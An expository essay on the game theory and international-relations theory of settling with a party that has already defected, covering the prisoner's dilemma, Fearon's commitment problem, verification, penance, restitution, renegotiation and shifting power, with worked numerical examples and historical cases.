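# Credible settlements with a party that has already defected, and the verification they require

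## What does it mean to settle with a party that has defected?

A settlement is an agreement that ends a conflict or restores cooperation after one side has defected. To defect is to break an agreement, or to take an advantage at another's expense when both sides would gain from mutual restraint. Under a settlement, the defector often keeps some of what it gained. These retained gains can be goods, land, weapons, capabilities or knowledge. A state may stop fighting but keep the land its army occupies, or promise to build no more weapons but keep those it built in secret. A company that copied a rival's process may agree to stop using it, though its engineers still know how it works.

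The harmed side has to decide whether to believe an offer from a party that has already taken advantage of it. A promise is credible if its maker will have reason to carry it out when the time comes. Sincerity is not enough, since a sincere party can find a year later that it would gain by breaking its promise. Most of the theory on this comes from work on repeated games and on bargaining before and during wars, and much of the practical experience comes from arms control.

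### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually model defection with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom can betray the other by confessing. A common set of payoffs follows, with player A's payoff first in each pair.

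| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, as does B in the same position, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of the four payoffs, so other numbers in the same order would produce the same dilemma. Many authors also require that players do better by both cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other, which is true here because 3 is more than the average of 5 and 0.

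In most settlements one side has to act first, for example by withdrawing troops or lifting sanctions. David Hume described this version of the problem in the eighteenth century. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each needs the other's help to harvest it. The farmer whose corn ripens later, who would have to help first, expects no help in return once his neighbour's harvest is safe. He therefore offers none, and both lose their crops. The neighbour would know whether he had been helped before deciding whether to help in return, but that doesn't protect the farmer who has to help first.

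Repetition can change the result, because players who expect to meet again can answer a defection in one round with a defection in the next. The weight of that threat depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a payoff in the next round is multiplied to get its value today. With δ = 0.9, 3 points in the next round are worth 2.7 now, and 3 points in every round from now on are worth 3/(1 − δ), or 30. With δ = 0.2, the same stream is worth only 3.75. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two interpretations of δ, which make little difference to the mathematics: the chance of another round, or the lower value a player puts on later payoffs. A government that expects to fall within the year can therefore behave much like one that does not care about the next decade.

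Suppose a player faces an opponent who will answer any defection by defecting forever. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Defecting now brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting when δ is 1/2 or more. No settlement is possible with this opponent after a defection, because a settlement requires a strategy that punishes and later forgives.

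Even with a high δ, cooperation is only one possible outcome, because two players who always defect are also each making the best reply to the other. A known end date creates another problem. In the final round, neither player has future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players rarely reason that far back, and in long games of fixed length they behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds. Still, a settlement with a fixed expiry date has a weak point that an open-ended one lacks.

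### Why deals fail

The dilemma explains the temptation to defect, but not why two sides that can talk, and that both see what they would lose in a conflict, fail to agree on terms. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated this as the central puzzle about war. Say that two states dispute something worth 100, that state A would win a war with probability 0.6, and that each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as fighting would. Such divisions exist under very broad conditions, yet states still go to war, and Fearon found two main mechanisms that could lead rational governments to do so.

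Settlements can fail because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to exaggerate or conceal them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and they made no real concessions in the negotiations. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much recent reforms had improved their own army, but they had no good way to convey this. The Russians would not have believed a bare announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. A defector with a hidden arsenal faces a similar difficulty when it offers to settle, because full disclosure would make the offer easier to believe but would also reveal where to strike.

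The other mechanism is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. This can happen even when neither side has any secrets. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Both know this, but without a sheriff neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repetition doesn't help, because the threat of future punishment deters defection only if the victim can still punish, and a gunslinger who trusts wrongly may be dead.

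Fearon also considered a weaker explanation, that some stakes cannot be divided, such as a throne with two claimants. Rivals could in principle alternate or draw lots. But the loser would have to honour the result, and Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are commitment problems. He holds that commitment problems can accompany a lack of information or be the main cause of a conflict on their own. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to states competing to build artificial superintelligence, and gives the commitment problem more weight as a source of pre-emptive war.

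Missing information and a lack of incentive to comply require different remedies. Inspectors can supply the information, but they cannot give a party a reason to keep a promise that no longer benefits it unless their findings lead someone to penalize a breach. After a defection, the harmed side usually faces both problems, because it does not know everything the defector holds and has recent evidence that the defector will break an agreement when it has an incentive to.

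### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Two farms that draw water from the same stream might agree on a daily limit for each. Monitoring means collecting information about what the parties do, in this case with a meter on each pump that records how much water passes through it. Verification means using that information to judge compliance. An inspector reads the meters, allows for their margin of error, checks whether an unmetered pipe runs to either field, and decides whether each farm has kept to its limit. Enforcement means penalizing a party in breach, as when the local water board shuts a farm's valve for a week because it took too much. The inspector's ability to find a breach and the board's authority to shut the valve each achieve little without the other.

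*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, uses "verification" for the whole process of gathering and analysing information to reach a judgement, and "monitoring" for the part that supplies the information. A narrower usage, which limits verification to the judgement, is more helpful after a violation, when the parties may accept the same data and still disagree about what it means. If a farm's meter reads slightly over the limit, the cause could be cheating or a faulty meter, and a farm that has cheated before will get less benefit of the doubt.

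Arms control verification uses instruments such as satellites, seismic sensors that pick up underground nuclear tests, and radiation detectors. *Verification and implementation*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, also lists baseline inspections, which establish what a party holds at the outset so that inspectors can compare later findings with it. UNIDIR does not ask for perfect detection, because a would-be violator can never be certain that it will escape notice, or for how long, and this uncertainty already has some deterrent effect. But detection must come early enough for the other parties to respond. Verification can do little to deter a state that does not care about getting caught and is willing to bear the consequences, so UNIDIR insists that verification is no substitute for enforcement.

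### What the defector keeps

Now suppose one of the farms used a hidden pipe to take extra water during a dry summer. The neighbour has found the pipe, and the offender offers to respect the limit from now on. How much this offer is worth depends on what the offender has gained from the extra water.

The farm that defected may have gained only a one-off profit from a larger crop. In that case, both farms start the next season with the same pumps, stream and temptations as before, and the neighbour has a grievance but no new reason to fear the defector.

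The position is different if the offender used the money to buy the plot where the stream rises, because it can now cut its neighbour off altogether. It has turned its profit into an asset that makes it stronger. Other such assets include weapons, strategic land and compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. The holder can return such an asset, destroy it or accept limits on its use, or the other side can acquire something to balance it. In the classical European balance of power, other states expected a state that had gained territory to allow them compensating gains, and sometimes it did. Fearon interprets this practice as a way for the gainer to reduce its rivals' incentive to attack before it grew stronger still.

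Knowledge is harder to deal with. While digging the trench for its pipe, the farm may have learned where the groundwater runs beneath both properties, and it will still know this after filling in the trench. The same is true of a laboratory that has mastered a weapon design or a method of training AI systems. Dismantling its equipment will delay a second violation but won't restore the situation before the first, so a settlement has to limit the materials, machines and sites that anyone would need to use the knowledge.

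The size of a gain is a poor guide to the danger it poses. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The land itself was almost worthless, but Stalin seems to have considered the islands necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the stronger position to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon suggests only that Stalin's inability to commit to demanding no more may have contributed to a war that both sides wished to avoid, and he notes that private information caused trouble too.

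The same is true in the game. A one-off profit from defecting doesn't change the payoffs in later rounds, so against an opponent who punishes forever, the defector still prefers to cooperate if its δ is above 1/2. If it keeps an asset that raises its payoff from a further defection from 5 to 7, its δ must be above 2/3. A defector with a δ of 0.6 would therefore cooperate after a one-off profit of any size, but would defect again if it kept the asset.

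### Stability and reward

A settlement with a party that has defected can be stable from now on, meaning that both sides will find it in their interest to keep to it given what each of them holds, and still reward the original defection by leaving the defector better off than if it had cooperated throughout. Suppose a player defects once against a cooperator and the two then return to cooperation. The defector collects 5 and then 3 in every later round, while the victim collects 0 and then 3. If δ is high enough, both have good reason to carry on, but the defector stays 2 points ahead of where steady cooperation would have put it, and the victim 3 points behind. Restitution, a payment from the defector to the victim, would have to reach 2 points to cancel the profit and 3 to make good the loss. Harsher terms may remove the reward entirely and still fail, because a party that expects to be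 defenceless, or to pay without end, may do better by breaking them.

Third parties care whether a settlement rewards the defector, even when it does not bind them, because they learn from it what they might get by defecting themselves. A harmed government knows they are watching and can therefore reject a settlement that would have held. Fearon points out that a leader may choose a costly war over a concession if the concession would lead other states to think that leader reluctant to fight, and that some accounts of the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam rest on this reasoning.

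Both questions assume that everyone knows who defected, but the parties often dispute that. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly Berlin supported Austria's plans against Serbia, because he expected the truth to make Germany look like the aggressor to the British public and to the Social Democrats at home. He also pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference. The historian Luigi Albertini, whom Fearon cites, concluded that the chancellor wanted any war to look like Russia's fault. A party that foresees an argument about blame has reason to prepare its evidence, and the farmer with the hidden pipe may well claim that his neighbour tampered with a meter the year before.

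Whether a settlement will hold depends mainly on what each side now possesses and could do with it, which negotiators can examine without agreeing on who defected. Judging whether the settlement rewards a defection, or who owes restitution, requires first deciding who defected. Two governments that will never agree on who started a conflict may therefore still be able to agree on limits and inspections.

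## Can cooperation restart if the defector keeps what it took?

Cooperation can restart even if the defector never returns what it took, provided that under the settlement it gives up at least as much as it gained by defecting. The farm with the hidden pipe can't return water that has already gone into its crops, but it could take less than its share next season while its neighbour takes more, or pay the neighbour in cash. Whether such a deal works depends on how much the defector gives up, and on whether both farms would carry out the deal once the pipe has been discovered.

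### Strategies after a defection

A strategy in a repeated game is a complete rule for what to do in every round, given what happened in earlier rounds. Under grim trigger, both players defect forever once either has defected. A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the other player's last move.

Tit for tat copes badly with a single defection when both players use it, though it looks more forgiving. If A defects once, perhaps by mistake, B copies the defection in the next round, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. A then copies B's defection, and the two keep taking turns to defect. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, call this a vendetta. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it gives each player an average of 2.5 points a round, where steady cooperation gives 3. A patient victim would do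 better not to retaliate. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, B can expect about 26 points from starting the vendetta and 30 from letting the defection pass, so its threat to retaliate is doubtful from the start.

Contrite tit for tat, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, avoids a cycle of retaliation by keeping track of who is at fault. Each player is in good or bad standing. A player who defects without provocation falls into bad standing and recovers by cooperating. A player in good standing who defects against one in bad standing keeps its good standing. A player cooperates unless it is in good standing and the other player is not. If A defects without provocation, B defects once while A cooperates, and then both return to cooperation.

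The table follows each rule after a single defection by A, with A's payoff first.

| Both players' rule | A defects | Next round | Round after that | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 forever |
| Tit for tat | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | alternating |
| Contrite tit for tat | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Immediate forgiveness | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

The defector does penance by cooperating for one round while the victim defects. *It's Payback Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2022) studies this arrangement under the name "Payback". The victim keeps defecting until the defector has cooperated once, and then goes back to cooperating.

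### How much penance is enough

A gains 2 points by defecting, then loses 3 in one round of penance, when it gets 0 instead of 3. Because the loss comes a round later, A discounts it to 3δ when deciding whether to defect. The prospect of penance therefore deters A if 3δ is at least 2, or δ is at least 2/3.

Once A has defected, it must also prefer serving the penance to refusing it. If it defects again, it gets 1 point instead of 0, but it still owes the penance in the next round and so loses 3δ. A will therefore serve the penance if δ is at least 1/3.

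A defector can therefore be willing to do penance and still not be deterred by it. With a δ of 1/2, a player gains 2 points by defecting and loses 1.5 by doing penance. Such a player would complete every penance and then defect again, gaining half a point each time, so its willingness to make amends is little help in predicting what it will do next.

A longer penance helps only up to a point. Two rounds would deter a player with a δ as low as 0.46, but the defector would begin the penance only if its δ was at least 0.58, because cooperation would resume later. With three rounds, that minimum rises to 0.69, so three rounds work for fewer players than one.

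If B forgives at once, A keeps its 2 points and loses nothing, so immediate forgiveness does not deter defection at any δ. Suppose instead that A expects forgiveness with probability q and one round of penance otherwise. The expected loss from defecting is then (1 − q) × 3δ. At δ = 0.9, this falls below the 2-point gain once q exceeds about 0.26. That limit rises only to 1/3 as δ approaches 1. Generous tit for tat, another strategy that Boerlijst and colleagues discuss, is exactly at the 1/3 limit because a player using it forgives one-third of defections.

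These figures assume that the defector made a one-off profit. Suppose it also keeps an asset that yields 0.2 points in every later round. At δ = 0.9, that income is worth 1.8 points, which raises the total gain to 3.8. One round of penance, a loss of 2.7 points, is then too little to deter defection, but two rounds, a loss of 5.1, are enough. The defector can keep the asset, but the penance must also offset its whole future yield. This works only if the asset does not also raise the payoff from a further defection.

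### Restitution

A payment can serve the same purpose as penance. At δ = 0.9, a defector that pays one round later must pay 2.22 points to cancel its gain of 2, or 3.33 to make up the victim's loss of 3. The smaller payment deters defection but doesn't fully compensate the victim. The same is true of penance, in which the defector loses 2.7 points after discounting, while the victim gets only 2 extra points a round later, worth 1.8.

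Deterrence thus depends on what the defector gained, whereas compensation depends on what the victim lost. In the example, the loss is larger, so full compensation would be more than enough to deter defection. In other disputes, the gain is larger. For instance, a company that copies a rival's process may earn more from it than the rival loses, so it could compensate the rival in full and still profit.

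These figures assume that the victim detects every defection. If it detects only half, a would-be defector expects to pay only half the settlement on average, so deterrence requires a payment of 4.44 points. Charging only for the victim's loss, 3.33 points, would leave defection profitable on average unless the victim detected at least two-thirds of defections. A defector might still fairly object to paying more than the damage it did. Better monitoring lowers the payment needed for deterrence, which may make a settlement easier to accept.

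The defector also needs a reason to compensate the victim. If refusing led to permanent mutual defection, the defector's expected future payoff at δ = 0.9 would be 10 points instead of 30, so it would willingly give up 4.44 points to avoid that. But the victim would lose just as much as the defector by carrying out the threat.

### Threats that both sides would rather skip

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) starts from a problem with grim trigger, the threat to stop cooperating for good after a single defection. The threat passes the usual test of credibility because neither player would gain by cooperating alone while the other defects. But that test leaves out the possibility that players who can talk could agree to drop the punishment. After a defection, the victim might propose that they overlook it and carry on, and if both believe that cooperation can last,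 they have little reason to give it up permanently. A defector who expects this has no reason to fear the threat.

Farrell and Maskin therefore apply a stricter test. A plan for a repeated game specifies what the players do after every possible history, including those in which someone has cheated. The plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if there is no history after which both players would rather switch to what it prescribes after some other history. Grim trigger fails because, after a defection, both players prefer the 30 points they would get if no one had defected to the 10 they now get.

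Penance survives renegotiation because no other plan would leave both parties better off. At δ = 0.9, a victim that insists on one round of penance gets 5 points in that round and then resumes cooperation, for a discounted total of 32. Forgiving at once would give each party 30. The defector would prefer that to the 27 it gets with penance, but the victim has no reason to agree. Any other plan that gave the defector more than 27 would give the victim less than 32.

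Farrell first conjectured, in 1983, that only endless defection would survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved the opposite for patient players, using punishments that always profit the player who carries them out. The version published in 1989 covers every feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. Farrell and Maskin report that steady cooperation survives renegotiation at every δ at which any credible threat could support it. In the example, that means every δ from 1/2 upwards, though near 1/2 the punishment has to be more elaborate than one or two rounds of penance.

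Cooperation is easier to sustain in the prisoner's dilemma than in many other games. Farrell and Maskin show that patient players can sustain an agreement if each can be punished in a way that leaves the offender worse off than under the agreement, however it resists, and the other player at least as well off. Such punishments are scarce in many games. When two firms compete on price, a firm that starts a price war to punish its rival also hurts itself. The firms can sustain an agreement to share the monopoly profit only if each receives almost a third of it. If they compete by choosing how much to produce, a ninth is enough. In a version of stone-scissors-paper in which both players lose when they choose the same thing, they cannot sustain any cooperation.

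This is a reason for a settlement to use penalties that benefit the victim, such as payments or a larger share of a common resource. If trade sanctions hurt the sanctioning country as much as the target, both have a reason to drop them. The results on price competition also suggest that very lopsided terms are fragile, because a party that gets little from an agreement has little to lose if the other side punishes it.

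The victim may gain little by insisting on penance, only 2 points in the example. If it expects the defector to refuse for one round before giving in, insisting is worth 29.8 points, slightly less than forgiving at once. The defector would lose more by refusing than it gained, so a victim that trusts this calculation should keep insisting. But a defector that can convince the victim it will keep refusing may avoid penance altogether, and real governments do sometimes hold out for a better deal.

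Some dispute that players would drop a punishment that hurts both. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by Geir Asheim in which an agreed norm keeps its force even after the players decide to set it aside. If they agree to skip a punishment, either can cheat at that moment and then demand a return to the norm, which prescribes no penalty for the cheating because neither player was following it at the time. Each player can foresee this and so distrusts a proposal to skip the punishment. Farrell and Maskin also doubt that their own test is right for three or more players, because some of the players could strike a separate deal. A defector facing a coalition has an obvious reason to seek one.

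### The one-time amnesty

A one-time amnesty leaves a past defection unpunished and comes with a warning that the next one will be punished. The victim usually has practical reasons to offer it: the defection has already happened, punishing it would take a lot of resources, and future cooperation is worth more than a long conflict. But the same reasons will apply after the next defection, so a defector who sees this will expect another amnesty, and the warning won't deter it.

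A pardon that nobody foresaw rewards the defector but gives no one a reason to defect. It does harm if people who saw it come to think another pardon is more likely. In the example, where δ = 0.9, a chance of forgiveness only a little over one in four is enough to make defection worthwhile.

The warning is easier to believe if something besides the victim's attitude has changed. Suppose the two farms shared the stream for years without meters, and the local water board pardons all past overuse on the day it installs them and gains the power to shut valves. The neighbour put up with overuse before because it couldn't prove it. With meters it can, so the reasons for the first pardon don't apply to a second. If the board had meters and valves all along, and pardoned a farm because shutting its valve would have been unpopular, the warning is harder to believe because shutting the valve will be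 just as unpopular next year.

A victim that expects to face other opponents later may have a further reason to be strict. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* introduces this with a puzzle that Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store operates in twenty markets, and in each one in turn, a rival decides whether to enter. The store can fight the rival or share the market, and fighting costs it more. In the last market it has no later rival to deter, so it shares. Fighting then has no purpose in any earlier market either, just as cooperation breaks down in a game with a known last round. The store's threat to fight is therefore worthless, even though it sounds sensible to most people.

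In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt about the store's preferences can restore its threat to fight. If rivals suspect that the store may be one of the few that prefer to fight, an ordinary store has reason to fight the early entrants, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it is ordinary and bring in all the others. In the terms of the earlier example, suppose a victim faces ten possible defectors in turn, each of whom could take 3 points from it. If it would lose 2 points by punishing the first, and pardoning the first would lead the other nine to defect, it does better to lose the 2 points than to risk losing 27.

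This argument supports a one-time amnesty less well than it may seem to. In the simplest version of the model, the feared type of player never forgives, so a single pardon destroys the victim's reputation. The victim can pardon once and keep its reputation only if onlookers believe it could be a type that forgives exactly once. A published cut-off date can help, because a later pardon would then visibly break a rule instead of adding another exception.

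Reputation also matters less as fewer opponents remain, and it works only if later opponents think their own case resembles the earlier one. A government that pardons a powerful neighbour may reveal little about how it would treat a weak one. Defectors can also build reputations for never giving in. When both sides refuse to yield because others are watching, they may fight for a long time over a stake that neither would have fought for in private.

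### Forgiveness when players make mistakes

Accidents strengthen the case for forgiveness, because even two players who both want to cooperate will eventually face a defection. Bigoni and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber published in 2012. Pairs of subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each round had a 0.875 probability of being followed by another. In five of the six treatments, random errors sometimes reversed a player's move, and the other player could not tell an error from a deliberate defection. When cooperating gave the other player four times what the cooperator gave up, and errors reversed one move in eight, two players using Payback could expect 38.8 points, compared with 30.6 for tit for tat and 19.6 for grim trigger. Without errors, players using any of the three rules would earn 48.

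Forgiveness can weaken deterrence, so Bigoni and colleagues also calculated how patient the players had to be for each rule to hold. In every treatment with errors, Payback required less patience (a lower δ) than grim trigger. Of the three rules, only Payback could hold in the treatment where cooperation paid least.

It is less clear which strategies the subjects used. Bigoni and colleagues fitted a set of twelve strategies to the subjects' moves and attributed Payback to between 7 and 17 percent of subjects, depending on the treatment. The estimated share using tit for tat, which had seemed common in the original analysis, fell to zero in four of the six treatments. These estimates are rough, since several strategies predict the same move in most rounds. Many subjects also seem to have been more lenient than Payback allows. In the treatment with the lower error rate, more than half are estimated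 to have waited for two or three defections in a row before retaliating. Waiting makes sense if a first defection is probably an accident, but it also lets a dishonest player defect now and then and blame chance.

Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated populations in which higher-scoring strategies spread. Players took turns, 5 percent of moves were errors, and the population could contain any of 26 simple strategies. A player using Forgiver answers a defection with one defection and then tries cooperation again, whatever the other player has done in the meantime. When cooperating gave the other player three times what the cooperator gave up, 77 percent of 10,000 random starting populations became cooperative mixtures made up mostly of Forgivers. Grim trigger took over in 18 percent, and constant defection in 5 percent.

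When the benefit was only twice the cost, grim trigger overtook the Forgiver mixture, winning in 52 percent of cases against 33 percent. Zagorsky and colleagues derive a condition for when Forgivers can keep out constant defectors in an endless game. At this error rate, the benefit must be about 2.3 times the cost, because below that ratio forgiving loses more than it gains.

Forgiver's single act of retaliation greatly reduces what a defector gains. In the simulation with a benefit of three, a constant defector scored 280 points over 100 rounds against a player who cooperated unconditionally, but only 148 against a Forgiver. Two Forgivers scored 175 with each other. These results support returning to cooperation after retaliating, but not an amnesty without retaliation.

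Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) prove a more general result in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*. They ask which strategies can repel an invasion of a given size by any combination of rivals when players are very patient and rarely make mistakes. No unforgiving strategy can, because players who forgive lose less after each mistake. One strategy that can is win-stay-lose-shift, under which a player cooperates only if both made the same move in the previous round. After one defection, both players defect once and then cooperate again. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, this would not deter defection, because the defector loses only 2δ in the round of mutual defection, which is always less than the 2 points it gained. Dal Bó and Pujals also acknowledge that experiments have found little evidence that people use the strategy.

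*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) examines how long to punish a defector when there is a deadline. Players can revise their choices at random moments until a fixed date, when only their final choices count. The researchers propose retaliating for a set fraction of the remaining time and then returning to the cooperative plan. The fraction must be large enough to deter defection but small enough to leave time for cooperation to resume. In their plans, cooperation starts at its highest level and declines as the deadline approaches.

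All these rules depend on the players seeing the same history. Boerlijst and colleagues found that contrite tit for tat copes well with a player who defects by accident, because both players know who is at fault. It fails when a player misperceives what the other did. If B wrongly believes that A has defected, B retaliates and considers itself in good standing. A sees a defection it did nothing to provoke, so it retaliates and also considers itself in good standing. Each then waits for the other to make amends, and they keep retaliating as they would under tit for tat. One faulty meter could put the two farms in this position, and being more willing to apologize would not help them, since neither believes it has done anything wrong.

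## When do retained gains make a promise of peace unbelievable?

A promise of peace becomes unbelievable when the gains a defector keeps will soon make it so strong that the other side would do better to fight at once. Penance and restitution can make defection unprofitable, but they lose their value if the defector will later be able to take back what it gave up. This is Fearon's commitment problem under shifting power. A party that will become stronger cannot bind itself now not to demand more later.

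Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for a few years of peace to grow stronger. Fearon thinks such a promise was not worth proposing, because a stronger Russia could have pressed further in the Balkans and Austria would have had to accept it. The weakening side fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. Fearon interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait in the same way, arguing that Iraq was never going to invade the United States but that control of so much oil would have given it lasting leverage over a country that relied on oil.

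### A two-period example

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, such as the yearly revenue of a province. If they go to war, the winner takes all that remains, which is 2 if they fight now and 1 if they fight later. One side is growing stronger and would win with probability p1 now and p2 later. War costs the other, weakening side c in either period.

By fighting now, the weakening side can expect 2(1 − p1) − c. If it settles, the most it can get today is the whole prize, 1. Tomorrow the rising side will offer it only as much as it could get by fighting then, which is (1 − p2) − c. A promise of more would be worthless, because the rising side could break it and the weakening side would have no better reply than war. The weakening side therefore fights now if

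2(1 − p1) − c > 1 + (1 − p2) − c,

which simplifies to p2 > 2p1. The cost of war drops out because settling does not save the weakening side anything: tomorrow the rising side can use the threat of war to extract the same amount from it.

Suppose p1 is 0.3. If p2 will be 0.7, fighting now is worth 1.4 − c to the weakening side and settling is worth at most 1.3 − c, so it fights even if the other side offers it everything today. If p2 will be 0.5, settling is worth up to 1.5 − c, so the two sides can agree. The formula also implies that a weakening side with less than an even chance of winning today never fights for this reason, since p2 would have to exceed 1.

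Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, analyses a two-period model that has the same condition when neither side discounts the future. When they do discount it, with discount factor δ, the weakening side fights if δp2 exceeds (1 + δ)p1 + (1 − δ)c. With p1 at 0.3, p2 at 0.7 and c at 0.2, it fights only if δ is above 0.83. Patience therefore makes war more likely in this model, although it helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

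The threshold also depends on how long the dispute will last and how the costs of war are spread over time. Fearon's version has endless rounds and a single increase in power after the first. Generous terms in that first round are worth little compared with all the later rounds, so a small shift in power is enough to cause a war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) assumes instead that war destroys a fixed share of the prize in every later round, which makes fighting less attractive. The table gives the threshold under each set of assumptions when p1 is 0.3.

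| Assumptions | The weakening side fights if p2 is above |
|---|---|
| Two periods, no discounting | 0.60 |
| Two periods, δ = 0.9, war costs 0.2 once | 0.66 |
| Endless rounds, δ = 0.9, war costs 0.2 once | 0.34 |
| Endless rounds, δ close to 1, war destroys a fifth of every prize | 0.55 |

In every version, peace depends on how far the retained gains will shift the odds, but nobody could work out from this how many missiles or chips a defector may safely keep.

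### Limiting power instead of promising restraint

A rising side whose future strength frightens its rival can offer to give up some of that strength. Fearon mentioned this possibility, and Chadefaux proves that shifts in power never lead to war when two sides have full information and can bargain over power itself.

In the two-period example, suppose the rising side's p2 will reach 0.7, which means war. If it gives up enough weapons to hold p2 at 0.6 and lets the other side have the whole prize today, the other side is just willing to settle. The rising side then gets nothing in the first period and 0.6 + c in the second. A war now would bring it 0.6 minus its own costs, so it does better by disarming. If it holds p2 down to 0.5, it can keep 0.1 of today's prize and still get 0.6 + c in total. A settlement can therefore leave gains in place if it stops them from raising p2 too far, and the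 lower it holds p2, the more of today's prize the rising side can keep.

States do bargain in this way. Chadefaux cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended with an agreement to remove Soviet missiles that would have greatly strengthened Moscow's bargaining position once they were operational, and the withdrawal of Indian and Pakistani troops from their common border in 2002. He also cites a less successful case, the French prime minister René Viviani's order of 30 July 1914 to pull French troops back ten kilometres along the whole German border. This reduced the risk of a French attack but did not address Germany's fear of Russia, and Germany declared war on France four days later.

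Chadefaux's proof also assumes that an agreed limit will hold until the next round of bargaining. The Treaty of Versailles demilitarized the Rhineland in 1919, but Germany sent troops back in on a single day in March 1936, and neither France nor Britain drove them out. If a party can reverse a limit faster than others can respond, the limit is only another promise. Chadefaux names other obstacles, including domestic politics, third parties, and the difficulty of separating military strength from wealth. He finds that bargaining over sources of power can also fail when one side values the future more than the other.

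A settlement can also be too expensive to guard. Powell points out that most models leave out the yearly cost of the forces needed to deter an attack. Suppose two equally strong sides evenly share a prize worth 1 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it but leave the winner with no one to deter. Each side can expect 0.4 a year from war. If it has to spend more than 0.1 a year to protect its half, it would do better to fight, even though neither side is growing stronger.

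### When the prize itself confers power

Parties often bargain over the land, weapons and factories they would use in a war. A party that concedes some of them is weaker in the next round of bargaining. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory. Each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it held in the previous round. One state makes a demand, and the other accepts it or fights.

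Fearon shows that a threatened state won't fight over the first slice of territory, even though each slice it gives up makes the next demand harder to resist, as long as a small transfer changes the odds of winning only a little. The state making demands can always find a slice so small that the other would rather lose it than fight. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, δ is 0.9 and war would do 0.2 of damage to the threatened state, each slice is 0.002 of the territory. A threatened state that began with half would lose everything in about 250 rounds, without a war.

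Whether the concessions ever stop depends on how much extra land helps in a war. When it helps only a little, almost any starting point leads to a stable division. When it helps a lot, the state that starts out larger takes all or nearly all of the smaller one's land. The peace holds in both cases, but in the second the larger state gains from every demand.

War returns if a small transfer of territory makes the aggressor's probability of winning jump, for instance because it includes a mountain pass or the far bank of a river. The aggressor can then no longer take a little territory harmlessly, and it cannot credibly promise to stop once it is across. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can be enough if the states are patient. Powell attributes this to Fearon's assumption that war causes a one-time loss, which is almost negligible compared with endless future benefits. If war instead destroys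 a fifth of all later benefits, the jump must be at least 0.25. Powell doubts that many rivers or ridges matter that much, though the loss of a whole defensive line might.

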